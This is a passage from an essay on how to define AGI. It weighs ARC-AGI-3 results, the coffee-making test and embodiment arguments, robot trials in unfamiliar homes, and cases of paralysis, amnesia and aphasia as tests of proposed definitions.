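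Success in other fields makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Faisal reports that ARC Prize connects the same abilities to two proofs from 2026, OpenAI's on the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Practice on coloured grids would not produce either proof. However, mathematics is another field where a computer can check an answer, and developers have trained models heavily on it. Marcus expects the latest models to keep doing best in such fields and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

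The third explanation is that RHAE measures efficiency only in moves. It leaves out priors and all earlier experience, which Chollet's definition counts, and it also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The people in San Francisco received $115 to $140 for a session in which they averaged about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which is at most about $21 a game. That gap could shrink quickly, and a definition of AGI need not include a price. But anyone who says that Astra learns as efficiently as a person should specify that they mean efficiency in moves.

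The games are also more structured than most things people learn. Their rules stay fixed, nothing happens while the player thinks, every level has a definite end, and a wrong move does little harm. The player has to find the goal, which removes one feature of Simon's well-structured problems, but the other features mostly remain. None of the newest models' scores come from the AI GameStore or from a long unfamiliar game like the fan-made Pokémon game, so nobody knows how well this ability carries over to games that are longer, messier or faster.

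### A remaining gap, and a test of invention

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that ability. By this definition, a machine that can't learn games that ordinary people learn in ten minutes is not AGI. Learning them would be progress but wouldn't prove that a machine is AGI, because it may still lack abilities that the games don't test.

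This helps explain why OpenAI could use the 99.9% to announce an era of AGI while the organisation that measured it would not. The foundation responds to each success by building a harder test, which invites the complaint that it is moving the goalposts. That complaint is weaker than usual here, because the foundation wrote in March, when every model was below 1%, that the gap was a moving target and that new versions would follow. Chollet had also said in 2024 that the process should stop when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, because he thinks AGI will be here at that point.

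ARC-AGI-4 may not fit that rule. The foundation plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

Whether failing the new test would count against AGI depends on how much invention its tasks require. People improvise all the time, for instance by making up a game for a bored child, and a machine that could not do this would lack an ordinary human ability. But few people ever produce an idea that changes a science. If the test requires ideas of that kind, a machine could fail it and still be as capable as most humans, so the failure would not count against AGI in the usual sense. The test will also need a way to recognise good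 new ideas. ARC-AGI-3's designers knew what counted as winning before anyone played, but they can't list every worthwhile invention in advance.

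## Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen: whether AGI needs a body

A program can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without a body. Some researchers think AGI should also be able to cope with the physical world, and the best-known test of this is making coffee in a stranger's home.

People usually attribute the test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but he was predicting that robots would never pass it. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes him as saying in an interview that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". Wozniak thought a person needs 10 or 20 years to learn everything involved, and that a computer would have to learn it the same way. The blog post argues that Deep Blue never had to learn chess, because its programmers did the learning. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak has also challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his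 house and brew a perfect cup.

AI researchers turned the prediction into a test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a short version in which a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives a stricter version, the "Wozniak Test":

1. The robot knocks or rings at the door and explains itself to the householder, who has agreed to the test but has no special knowledge of robots.
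2. Once the householder invites it in, it finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment.
3. It makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room.
4. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

Some of this also comes up in video games. A Pokémon player has to find buildings and talk to characters, for instance. But the test also has features that none of the games discussed so far share:

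- The robot has to control force. It must grip a cup firmly enough to hold it and gently enough not to break it, while a key press in Pac-Man always produces the same move.
- Nobody has given it a short list of possible actions. Its arm can move in countless ways, and most of them are useless.
- It can't restart after scalding someone or dropping the coffee pot.
- No program determines what is in the cupboards, and no score shows whether the householder likes the coffee.

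People who say that AGI needs a body may mean any of four things:

- Having a body is part of what intelligence is.
- A system needs a body to acquire intelligence.
- A system needs a body for its words to mean anything.
- Physical skill is one of the abilities that AGI must have.

The coffee test directly measures only physical skill, so a robot that reasons well might still fail it. A robot that passed might have learned most of what it knew from other people's experience.

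### Intelligence as staying alive

Bruiger (2021) argues in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that having a body is part of what intelligence is. The body must be that of an organism, which maintains itself and depends on its surroundings to stay alive, so what happens there matters to it. Sensors and limbs are not enough, and today's robots do not meet this standard. Bruiger argues that unless an AI is an artificial organism, its intelligence belongs to the people who made it, even if it can make excellent coffee in every house in the country.

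One objection is that machines might think without living, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Bruiger answers that flight also involves wanting to get somewhere, and that this motive comes from living creatures. But an aeroplane still flies when its passengers supply the motive.

The larger problem is that this idea of intelligence has little to do with breadth of ability. Bruiger defines intelligence in biology as the ability to survive and accepts that all living things have it. A bacterium would be intelligent, while a program that could do every office job would not be. One can use the word this way, but doing so does not help us decide whether a machine's abilities are about as broad as a human's. Bruiger's argument is more useful for thinking about whether anything matters to a machine. It also gives a reason not to build an artificial organism, since its goals could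 conflict with those of its makers.

### Learning without a body

In his 1990 essay *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI should start with sensing and acting. Animals that could move around and respond well to their surroundings took billions of years to evolve, while writing and expert knowledge appeared very recently. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense and act.

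One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had no central plan. One part of the program drove the robot up to a can without signaling to the arm that a can was there. The arm began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Herbert did this without the detailed internal model of the world that many robots of the time relied on.

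Brooks was right that sensing and acting are hard. Scientific American describes a similar observation from 1988, *Moravec's paradox*, that what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, and vice versa. But Brooks was wrong about which abilities machines would gain first, because language models learned to write essays and prove theorems before any robot could reliably make a bed in an unfamiliar house.

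Hubert Dreyfus, who had doubted that computers could master chess, gave a different reason for thinking that intelligence depends on a body. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he pointed out that chairs suit people because of how our bodies bend and tire. If our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, ordinary chairs would be useless. Dreyfus thought people understand such things by having bodies and living among other people, and that nobody could write all of this knowledge down as a list of facts.

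Dreyfus had a good case against programs that relied on hand-written facts. But language models can learn a lot about chairs from text without anyone preparing a list, and can answer questions about how a chair for a flamingo should differ from an ordinary one. A defender of Dreyfus could rightly point out that people with bodies wrote the text, but this only shows that somebody needed a body, not that the learner does.

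Robots can also learn from bodies other than their own. The robot maker Figure announced in *Project Go-Big* that its robots could find their way through cluttered spaces after training only on video filmed from people's points of view. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a model called π0.7 that folded clothes with two industrial arms. The model had trained on those arms for other tasks, but all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller machines. These results show that a robot can learn a physical skill without first practicing it in its own body. They do not show that text alone can teach a machine to fold a shirt, because the robots still needed records of physical activity.

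### Words and the things they refer to

A machine might talk sensibly about coffee without understanding the word. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this problem by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to.

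Harnad proposed connecting some words to the senses and defining the rest using those words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a striped horse, and will probably recognise a zebra the first time they see one. A machine would likewise need to be able to recognise the things its basic words refer to.

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) ask whether someone can eat a particular banana. The answer could depend on who owns it, whether the meal has started, and whether the banana is made of wax. They argue that even an explanation of ripeness eventually relies on other people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without getting ill.

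But the person answering need not be one of the people who ate the bananas. Most people know that some mushrooms are deadly only because someone told them, and they still understand the warning. Harnad's argument is also weaker against models that process images, because such a model can often pick out a zebra in a photograph. A camera gives it some connection between words and things, even without arms or legs. Harnad would still want it to interact with those things, which is a stronger requirement than recognising them.

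Under a definition of AGI based on abilities, poor grounding matters if it causes mistakes. If a model described a kitchen accurately but kept giving instructions that would spill the coffee, its words might lack some connection to the world that people's words have. But a model whose instructions worked as well as a person's in thousands of kitchens would have the ability the definition requires, though people could still disagree about whether it really understood its instructions.

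### Neurons that played Pong

A weaker idea of embodiment requires only a loop in which a system senses something, acts, and senses the result. A Pac-Man bot has such a loop but can only play Pac-Man, so a loop is not enough for general intelligence. A physical body isn't enough either, since a welding robot has one and can only weld.

Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment allows a virtual environment. But they add that the agent's experience should mirror a human's understanding of the world, and this condition excludes Pac-Man.

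The importance of the wording became clear in 2022, when Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs published *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. They grew roughly 800,000 mouse or human neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected it to a simplified version of Pong:

1. Electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that represented the ball's position. The place of the stimulation showed how high the ball was, and its frequency showed how far away.
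2. A computer measured the activity in other areas of the culture and moved the paddle up or down according to which area was more active.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a short, regular signal. When it missed, they received four seconds of irregular stimulation.

The design came from a theory that neurons act to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, the cultures should learn to hit the ball because misses bring unpredictable signals.

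In the last 15 minutes of each 20-minute session, cultures that received this feedback kept the ball in play longer on average than in the first five, while cultures without feedback did not improve. This comparison is the best evidence that the feedback caused the learning. But the effect was small, and rallies still averaged fewer than two hits. Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues later found that the cultures improved more than standard reinforcement learning programs that had played the same small number of rallies. That suggests the cultures had good skill-acquisition efficiency, but only at one very simple game.

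The word "sentience" caused the most argument, because most people take it to mean the ability to feel. Kagan and colleagues had defined it as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In a 2023 letter to the same journal, Fuat Balcı and many other researchers argued that the experiment did not justify calling the cultures sentient or intelligent. They were right about the ordinary meaning of "sentient", since longer rallies are not evidence of feeling.

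The term "embodied" has a similar problem. The neurons were physical, but their only "body" in the game was a paddle on a screen. If a paddle counts as a body, a program that learns Pac-Man is embodied too, and embodiment can't explain why people are more general than Pac-Man programs.

### Robots in thirty unfamiliar homes

Robots have folded laundry and wiped tables in demonstrations for years. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest difficulty is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, because every home is different.

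On September 17, 2026, Figure published the results of a test of this ability. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". A humanoid robot controlled by the neural network Helix 2.5 tried to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, gives the result as 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%.

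The scoring was strict. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the technology news service of the Chinese company Tencent, Figure applied these rules:

- In the living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys.
- It had to fold the towel completely and put it in a basket.
- On the bed, it had to move the pillows and the corners of the quilt into the top third and leave the bedding flat.
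- A partly finished chore counted as a failure, and so did any trial where a person stepped in for safety.

When partial success earns no credit, small errors add up. Suppose a robot has to put away 14 toys and has a 96% chance of succeeding with each one, independently of the others. It will put them all away in about 56% of its attempts (0.96¹⁴). To raise that to 99%, it would need to succeed with each toy about 99.93% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because the 56% covers all three chores, but they show how a robot can look competent in a video and still be unreliable.

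Figure also tested what the robot had gained from Index, its large collection of recorded human behaviour. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a network with the same design and the same training on the chores, but without Index, succeeded in 9% of trials. Helix 2.5 had started from random settings and learned from Index before it trained on the chores. The previous model, Helix 02, had started from an existing model of images and language. The jump from 9% without Index to 56% with it is therefore strong evidence that recordings of people help robots cope with unfamiliar homes. It also supports a modest version of what Brooks and Dreyfus believed, since records of bodily activity were very useful for learning physical skills, even though the recordings were of people rather than the robot itself.

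The robot had no new training for these homes, which it had never seen, and Figure checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in its training on the chores. But the robot had practised all three chores elsewhere, so this is closer to playing Ms. Pac-Man in a new maze than to learning a new game. It is still a considerable achievement, because real bedrooms can differ in far more ways than mazes can, and the earlier model needed data from the place where it would work.

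The result is weaker evidence about making coffee, because a clumsy grip can spill hot water or break glass but does little harm to toys, towels or quilts. The three chores also did not require the robot to ask a stranger how they take their coffee, or to work out what an unfamiliar machine's buttons do. In 2024 an earlier Figure robot operated a coffee machine after learning from videos, but operating one familiar machine is much easier than being able to operate any machine in any kitchen.

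If a robot passes the coffee test, how it passed will matter, because a company could record coffee-making in thousands of kitchens and produce a robot that did little else. The Foresight Institute argued that programming a robot for every kind of kitchen would cost too much, so the only economical solution would be a robot that could learn any similar chore. Companies can now prepare on a much larger scale than that argument assumed. Brookfield, Figure's partner in collecting data, owns more than 100,000 homes, and Tencent's report mentions a commitment of $3.5 billion in computing power to train Helix.

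MIRI gives an earlier example of the same problem. Someone in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google made the task easier by mapping the roads precisely in advance. The coffee test would be better evidence of generality if the householder could choose a different chore on the day, such as repotting a plant or packing a suitcase, so that no company could train a system specifically for it.

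### Leaving physical tasks out of the definition

Alan Turing's original test required only written conversation. Harnad thought a full test should also include physical ability. In his *total Turing test*, a machine must do everything that people can do with objects and other people, so well that nobody can tell it from a person.

Many newer definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, for instance, refer to non-physical tasks.

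There are good reasons to leave physical tasks out of the definition of AGI, even though this may seem to make AGI easier to achieve. A robot that plans brilliantly but has a weak motor in its arm would fail the coffee test because of the motor. People with paralysis plainly have general intelligence, so a rule that AGI must lift a cup would be hard to defend. Tests on a computer are also cheaper and easier to repeat.

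Tan and Jaiswal consider the objection that moving around and handling objects belong to robotics, not AGI. They answer that one could exclude vision and language on the same grounds, until only abstract reasoning was left. They also note that even a high-level plan has to be physically possible. A system can't plan a route for a heavy robot without considering whether the floor will hold it and whether the ceiling is high enough.

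Their second argument is better, but it shows that AGI needs knowledge of the physical world, not that it needs a body. An engineer can work out whether a floor will hold a robot without picking the robot up. A test could separate this knowledge from the hardware by having a machine and a person each make coffee with the same remote-controlled robot. If only the person succeeded, the hardware could not explain the machine's failure.

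Tan and Jaiswal also predicted that most discerning researchers would not be fully convinced by an AGI until it had successfully controlled a robot in the real world for a long time. Their prediction is about what would persuade researchers, and it does not show that a system without a robot must lack general intelligence. OpenAI announced an era of AGI without waiting for such a demonstration.

A definition of AGI that leaves out physical tasks can mislead people who use it to make forecasts. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed an "employment test", which requires machines to be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. Many of those jobs involve lifting patients, repairing pipes or cooking. A system that matched people at everything they do on a computer could transform an accounting firm and still leave a hospital short of nurses. Someone who read that this system was AGI,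 and assumed it could do any human job, would expect far too much of it.

Limiting the definition to screen tasks also removes a useful kind of evidence. Kitchen work, unlike mathematics or programming, has no automatic check on the result, and a failed attempt can have serious consequences. A screen-only definition can make up for some of this by including long, messy work with no automatic score, such as organising a move between offices, but that wouldn't test whether the machine can do the physical work.

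## People with impairments as tests of a definition

Paralysed people show that lifting a cup cannot be a condition of general intelligence. The same argument can test any other requirement that someone proposes for AGI. If T is the required ability, it runs:

1. This person is generally intelligent.
2. This person cannot do T.
3. So T is not necessary for general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because a single exception disproves a claim about everyone. Someone who wants to keep T in the definition has to deny a premise or argue that a machine should have to do more than a person to count as generally intelligent. Some cases support the premises much better than others, depending on the clinical details.

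### Paralysis

The physicist Stephen Hawking is the usual example. In 1963 doctors diagnosed him with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary muscles. *Stephen William Hawking* (2020), a biographical memoir, reports that he lost the ability to write equations by hand in 1974–75. In 1985 a tracheotomy, an opening in the windpipe, ended his natural speech. Students and colleagues wrote formulas on a blackboard for him, and he later spoke through a synthesiser. He went on doing original physics, so nobody would seriously deny either premise in his case.

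The memoir quotes a Caltech colleague who saw Hawking, without the use of his hands, develop an "amazing ability" to manipulate geometric ideas in his head. The colleague thought this gave him insights he might never have had otherwise. *Is there a relationship between Stephen Hawking's worldview and his physical disability?* (2018) also connects his disability with his habit of thinking about black holes as collapsing, changing objects. That connection is speculative, but the colleague's account is enough to show that a person can reach the same result by another route. A definition should therefore require the result, such as a solved equation, and leave the method open.

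People with locked-in syndrome can move even less. Damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, leaves them conscious but able to move little except their eyes. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter.

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues cited Hawking's case in arguing that current language models already have general intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations "in no way diminished his intelligence". They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

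That conclusion is sound, but it answers only the claim about physical skill, which is one of four claims people make about bodies. Hawking could see, hear and feel pain, and he chose what to work on. Will Conner, a reader of the blog, objects that the passage seems to put Hawking in the same class as a brain in a vat, which Chen and his colleagues also mention. Another reader, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and his colleagues began by defining AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. Some of those tasks involve movement, so it is odd to dismiss the demand for a body as a bias toward humans. Chen and his colleagues could reply that "almost all" allows exceptions, and that losing movement did not stop Hawking from thinking.

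### Losing an ability and never having had it

Hawking was about 21 when he learned of his illness. His case shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing nearly all movement, but it can't show that someone who had never moved would have acquired it.

Helen Keller's case comes closer to answering that question. An illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand, and Keller later graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote several books. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) uses her education as evidence that a learning machine would not need legs or eyes, and that teaching can succeed whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller could touch, smell and move around, and she had seen and heard for a year and a half. Her case shows that a person can learn with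 much less sensory input than most people have, but not that a person could learn with none.

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman he called Madeleine, who had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. She had never used her hands to explore things, and other people had read to her all her life, but she spoke fluently and knew a great deal. Her case became part of a long argument between the sociologist Harry Collins and philosophers including Hubert Dreyfus. Collins holds that people can learn to talk competently about activities they have never taken part in if they spend enough time talking with those who have. His critics complained that he did not treat the body as a whole. In their view, a woman who cannot use her hands still has a body that feels things and that other people move around. Collins answers this criticism in *The trouble with Madeleine* (Collins, 2004).

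Both sides made concessions in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007). Evan Selinger challenged Collins to explain how something with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins accepted that his evidence did less to show that the body is irrelevant than he had thought, but replied that the body his critics needed was only a "vestigial thing". He proposed the more practical question of how much the ability to join a society and its language shrinks as the body is reduced. Dreyfus agreed that both had a point, but maintained that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

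Collins also predicted, in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (Collins, 2008), that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test until somebody found a way to embed it in "lived social life", though it might need no more than a minimal body. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, according to an article by Johnson for the university. Collins could answer that the test was not demanding enough, but the model had become fluent from text, without growing up among people. No human case could have shown that this was possible, because every human has had some kind of body and some contact with others.

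### Dense amnesia and the game of Tetris

In 1953, when Henry Molaison was 27, a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, he could afterwards hold new information in mind for about 30 seconds but hardly ever formed a lasting memory of it. He still understood jokes and enjoyed crosswords. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 or 72, both above the average of 100.

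Those scores support the first premise less than they seem to. A person can answer most IQ test questions quickly and without remembering anything from the day before, so the test hardly measures what Molaison had lost. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a 24-year-old whose verbal IQ was also 116. Brain inflammation had damaged his hippocampi, which are important for forming new memories, and his poor memory made him give up his PhD. Someone who thinks general intelligence includes building up knowledge over months could say that both men had lost part of it. So the argument can't settle the matter, because its first premise assumes what the two sides disagree about.

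The second premise also needs qualifying, because Molaison could still learn some things. In one experiment, he traced the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He got faster and made fewer mistakes over three days, although he did not remember the sessions. He could also draw an accurate floor plan of a house his family had moved into five years after the operation, having walked through its rooms every day for years.

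Other people with amnesia show a similar pattern. In Schapiro (2019), patients with hippocampal damage at first learned a motor task about as well as people without amnesia. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on a memory disorder caused by alcohol abuse and a lack of thiamine. It reports suggestions that patients' ability to learn skills is relatively well preserved and can help them live more independently.

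Psychologists often summarise such results by saying that people with amnesia can learn skills but not facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) argues that this is too simple, because Molaison needed to hear the instructions again each time. His movements became more precise, but someone else had to tell him what to do, and the paper considers knowing what to do part of any skill. A tennis player who hits the ball cleanly but has to be told how the game works before every match has not fully learned tennis.

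Tetris is a good test of this disagreement. The player turns and positions falling blocks to complete rows, which takes both quick fingers and some planning. In the best-known experiment, the sleep researcher Robert Stickgold and his colleagues had 12 beginners, 10 experts and 5 people with amnesia play for several hours over three days. Scientific American's *Tetris Dreams* reports that the beginners and experts improved considerably but the people with amnesia did not, and that most of the five had to learn the game again every day. These results contradict the claim in some popular accounts that people with amnesia improve at Tetris exactly as much as anyone else.

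The popular claim may have grown out of the study's more surprising result, about the images people see as they fall asleep. *Replaying the Game* (2000), the original paper, reports that three of the five people with amnesia saw falling Tetris pieces, although they could not recall playing. Harvard Gazette's *Just sleep on it* (2000) reports that one woman asked the researcher at her bedside who she was talking to and why anyone was in her room, and later described little squares coming down a screen. One participant also put her fingers on the right keys at the start of a session without remembering the game. These players had clearly retained something from playing, but not enough to raise their scores much.

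Winter's *Implicit and Explicit Cognitive Functioning in Hippocampal Amnesia* describes a man who had been severely amnesic since age eight. He learned Tetris relatively slowly, although he did well on most tests of learning without conscious memory. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results fit Stanley and Krakauer's view. A Tetris player benefits from remembering plans, such as leaving one column open for a long piece, while tracing a star takes little planning.

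Molaison had 27 years of normal memory to draw on, but the man's amnesia began early, so his case is also relevant to how intelligence is acquired. Other researchers have described children who suffered hippocampal damage at birth or a few years later. They could barely remember the events of a day, yet they went to ordinary schools and learned to read. So general intelligence can develop without a normal memory for events. But these children kept the facts they learned, so their cases don't show that it could develop without any lasting learning.

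### Severe aphasia and adapted tests

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. The psychologist Rosemary Varley and her colleagues tested three men whose aphasia was so severe that they could not reliably use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. All three could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, where the order of the steps matters. An examiner who gave them only word problems read aloud might have concluded that they could not calculate.

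A person may fail a test because they lack the *capacity* to do what it tests, or because they lack *access*, meaning that they can do it but the test has no suitable way to give them the problem or receive their answer. Hawking's difficulty with equations was one of access, and a colleague could solve it by writing them out for him. Molaison's difficulty remembering new facts was mainly one of capacity, though written notes could partly make up for it.

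Psychologists try to remove barriers to access without making the test easier. They can ask a blind person spoken questions about word meanings and leave out the picture puzzles. For someone who is deaf or has aphasia, they can demonstrate a task with gestures and use puzzles in which the person points to the missing part of a pattern. Someone who cannot point may be able to choose an answer by looking at it, or by blinking when the examiner reaches it.

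A person who can give only one signal, such as a blink, can still take a full test. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining options, so five answers can pick out one of 2⁵ = 32 items, enough to cover the English alphabet. The test will take much longer, but the person can eventually express anything that can be spelled.

Adapting a test has its own risks. If the examiner removes a time limit, the test no longer measures speed, and its scores can't be fairly compared with those of people who took it under the usual rules. A helper may also supply the answers. In *facilitated communication*, a helper supports the hand or arm of a non-speaking person at a keyboard. When researchers showed each of them a different picture, the typed word usually named the helper's picture. The helpers had believed that the words came from the other person.

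A language model's harness raises the same problem, because it can give the model access to a game or do part of the playing. Researchers can measure how much of the playing the harness does by connecting it to a much weaker model, or to a program that chooses at random. Whether an adjustment is fair also depends on what the test is for. Pausing a game while a slow model thinks is fair in a test of planning, but not in a test of quick reactions.

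### Missing one ability and missing several

Each of these people lacked one important ability, or a few related ones, and had most of the others. Keller could move, remember and use language, and Molaison could see, hear, walk and talk. The cases show that an intelligent person can lack any one of the abilities on the list, but they don't show that an intelligent person could lack all of them at once.

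People sometimes defend language models one objection at a time. If a critic says that a model has no body, no lasting memory and no goals of its own, the defender can answer at least the first two objections by naming a person with a similar impairment. But Hawking had a good memory and Molaison had a working body, so neither case shows what happens when both are missing. The critic still has to show that the model's remaining abilities are too few, because a long list of missing ones does not prove that.

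A definition can account for this by requiring a minimum number of abilities without requiring any particular one. For example, it could list movement, sight, hearing, lasting memory and language, and require any three. Hawking, Keller, Molaison and the men with aphasia would all qualify, but a system with only language and sight would not. The list and the number three are invented, and a real definition would have to justify both. It would also have to specify how much of each ability is enough.

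### Are language models like people with amnesia?

This comparison is common in discussions of AI, and viewers made it when Claude deleted its notes while playing Pokémon. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, likens language models to people with various neurological conditions, including the memory disorder that Oudman and colleagues reviewed. He adds that such deficits do not mean a person lacks general intelligence.

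Language models do resemble Molaison. Developers normally stop changing a model's network before they release it, so the model keeps what it learned in training but does not add to it by itself. During a task, it can use its *context*, the text and images it receives with each request. Once the context is gone, the model depends on notes, like the hero of the film *Memento*. *Memory* (Thompson, 2005) uses that character, who writes messages to himself, sometimes on his own skin, to explain this kind of amnesia. Molaison and language models also both acquired their general knowledge before lasting learning stopped.

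There are differences in both directions, however:

| | Molaison | A typical language model |
|---|---|---|
| New information held in mind | About 30 seconds | Up to hundreds of pages, for as long as they stay in the context |
| Practice at a skill | Could leave a lasting improvement | Leaves none in the network unless developers train it again |
| Facts met again and again | Sometimes stayed, like the plan of his house | Stay only in notes or other stored text |
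| Repair | None known | Developers can add memory software or retrain the model |

Within one long task, a model is therefore much less impaired than Molaison was. Over many separate tasks, a model without notes is more impaired, because Molaison could get better at tracing a star even though he didn't remember having done it before. Some of a model's forgetfulness comes from its harness. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better at ARC-AGI-3 after OpenAI changed its memory settings, which suggests that part of the problem had been access to its memory.

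If Molaison was generally intelligent, a model's lack of lasting memory cannot by itself prove that the model is not. But the comparison gives no positive reason to think that a model is intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, another commenter at Daily Nous, argues that evidence for intelligence depends partly on what we know about where the behaviour came from. We know that other people have brains like ours, so we can infer a lot from a few sensible answers. Engineers built the model to produce good answers, and it may have trained on similar questions. An IQ score of 116 is therefore better evidence about a person than about a model, though solving problems unlike anything in the model's training can make up for this.

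The former PhD student's case shows why the memory problem still matters in practice. His reasoning was largely intact, but he could not continue a project that depended on remembering months of earlier work. An employer who wants a machine to take over a job for a year will care whether it can remember that much, even if it scores well on a test that takes an afternoon.

### Definitions that most people would fail

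A related argument is that if most people do not meet a definition of AGI, it requires more than general intelligence, because people are the standard example of general intelligence. Critics have used this argument against definitions that require a machine to do more than half of all human jobs, or anything that any human can do on a computer. Nobody meets the second definition, because it combines the abilities of different people, such as proving theorems, writing novels and translating Finnish. Chen says in Johnson's article that people often expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, "but no individual human can do that".

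Lowering the requirement to typical performance on every task would still exclude most people. Suppose a definition lists 20 tasks and half of all people reach the required level on each. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a million would reach it on all 20 (0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001). Mental abilities tend to go together, so more people would pass in reality, but most would still fail at least one task. A definition that most people can meet therefore has to allow failure on some tasks.

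In 2023 Shane Legg defined AGI as better-than-typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He added that some critics now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass, which he took as a sign of progress. Marcus replied that Legg himself had moved the goalposts. About 18 months earlier, Marcus had proposed a definition that required human-like flexibility and resourcefulness, and reliability at least comparable to a person's. He recalls no controversy about it. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI with five criteria, two of which were beyond ordinary untrained people.

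Marcus's main argument is about what machines are for. People are bad at long multiplication, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better at it than the average person, or even the best person. In his view, an AGI should do what people ask, decline what it can't do, and know which requests it can handle. He compares Legg's standard to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

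This is a good reason to demand reliability before using a machine, but the calculator is a poor model for a definition of general intelligence because, although it is always right, it can do almost nothing except arithmetic. A person who makes mistakes in long multiplication is still more general than a calculator. Marcus is more convincing when he says that generality means coping with new things, as Chollet also argued.

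One could also defend a high bar by pointing to how people use the term "AGI". Many use it in forecasts about machines that will transform science or the economy, which most individual humans could not do. Forecasters can reasonably want a name for such a machine, but "AGI" then means a milestone well above ordinary general intelligence, and a system that falls short of it may still be as generally intelligent as most people.

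### Intellectual disability and moral standing

None of the people described so far had an intellectual disability, which involves significant limits in reasoning and everyday skills that begin in childhood. There are good reasons to hesitate before using severe intellectual disability as another test case. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has a severe intellectual disability, has objected to other philosophers comparing people like her daughter with animals to make points about moral status. Such arguments reduce people to examples, and the writers who make them often know little about those people's lives.

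Her concern also applies to gentler uses of disability. Saying that "even" Hawking was intelligent suggests that his intelligence was in doubt, and a list of what Keller couldn't do leaves out most of what she did. For a question of pure logic, an imaginary person works just as well. Real cases help answer questions of fact, such as whether someone can calculate after losing grammar, but a writer who uses them should describe accurately what the person could do.

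If a definition of AGI requires abilities as broad as a typical adult's, some people with severe intellectual disabilities will not meet it. This does not refute the definition, because its yardstick is the typical adult and it does not imply that every human being meets it. A low test score also does not show what a person can do, because many tests depend on speech, quick movement or familiarity with school, and access problems are common.

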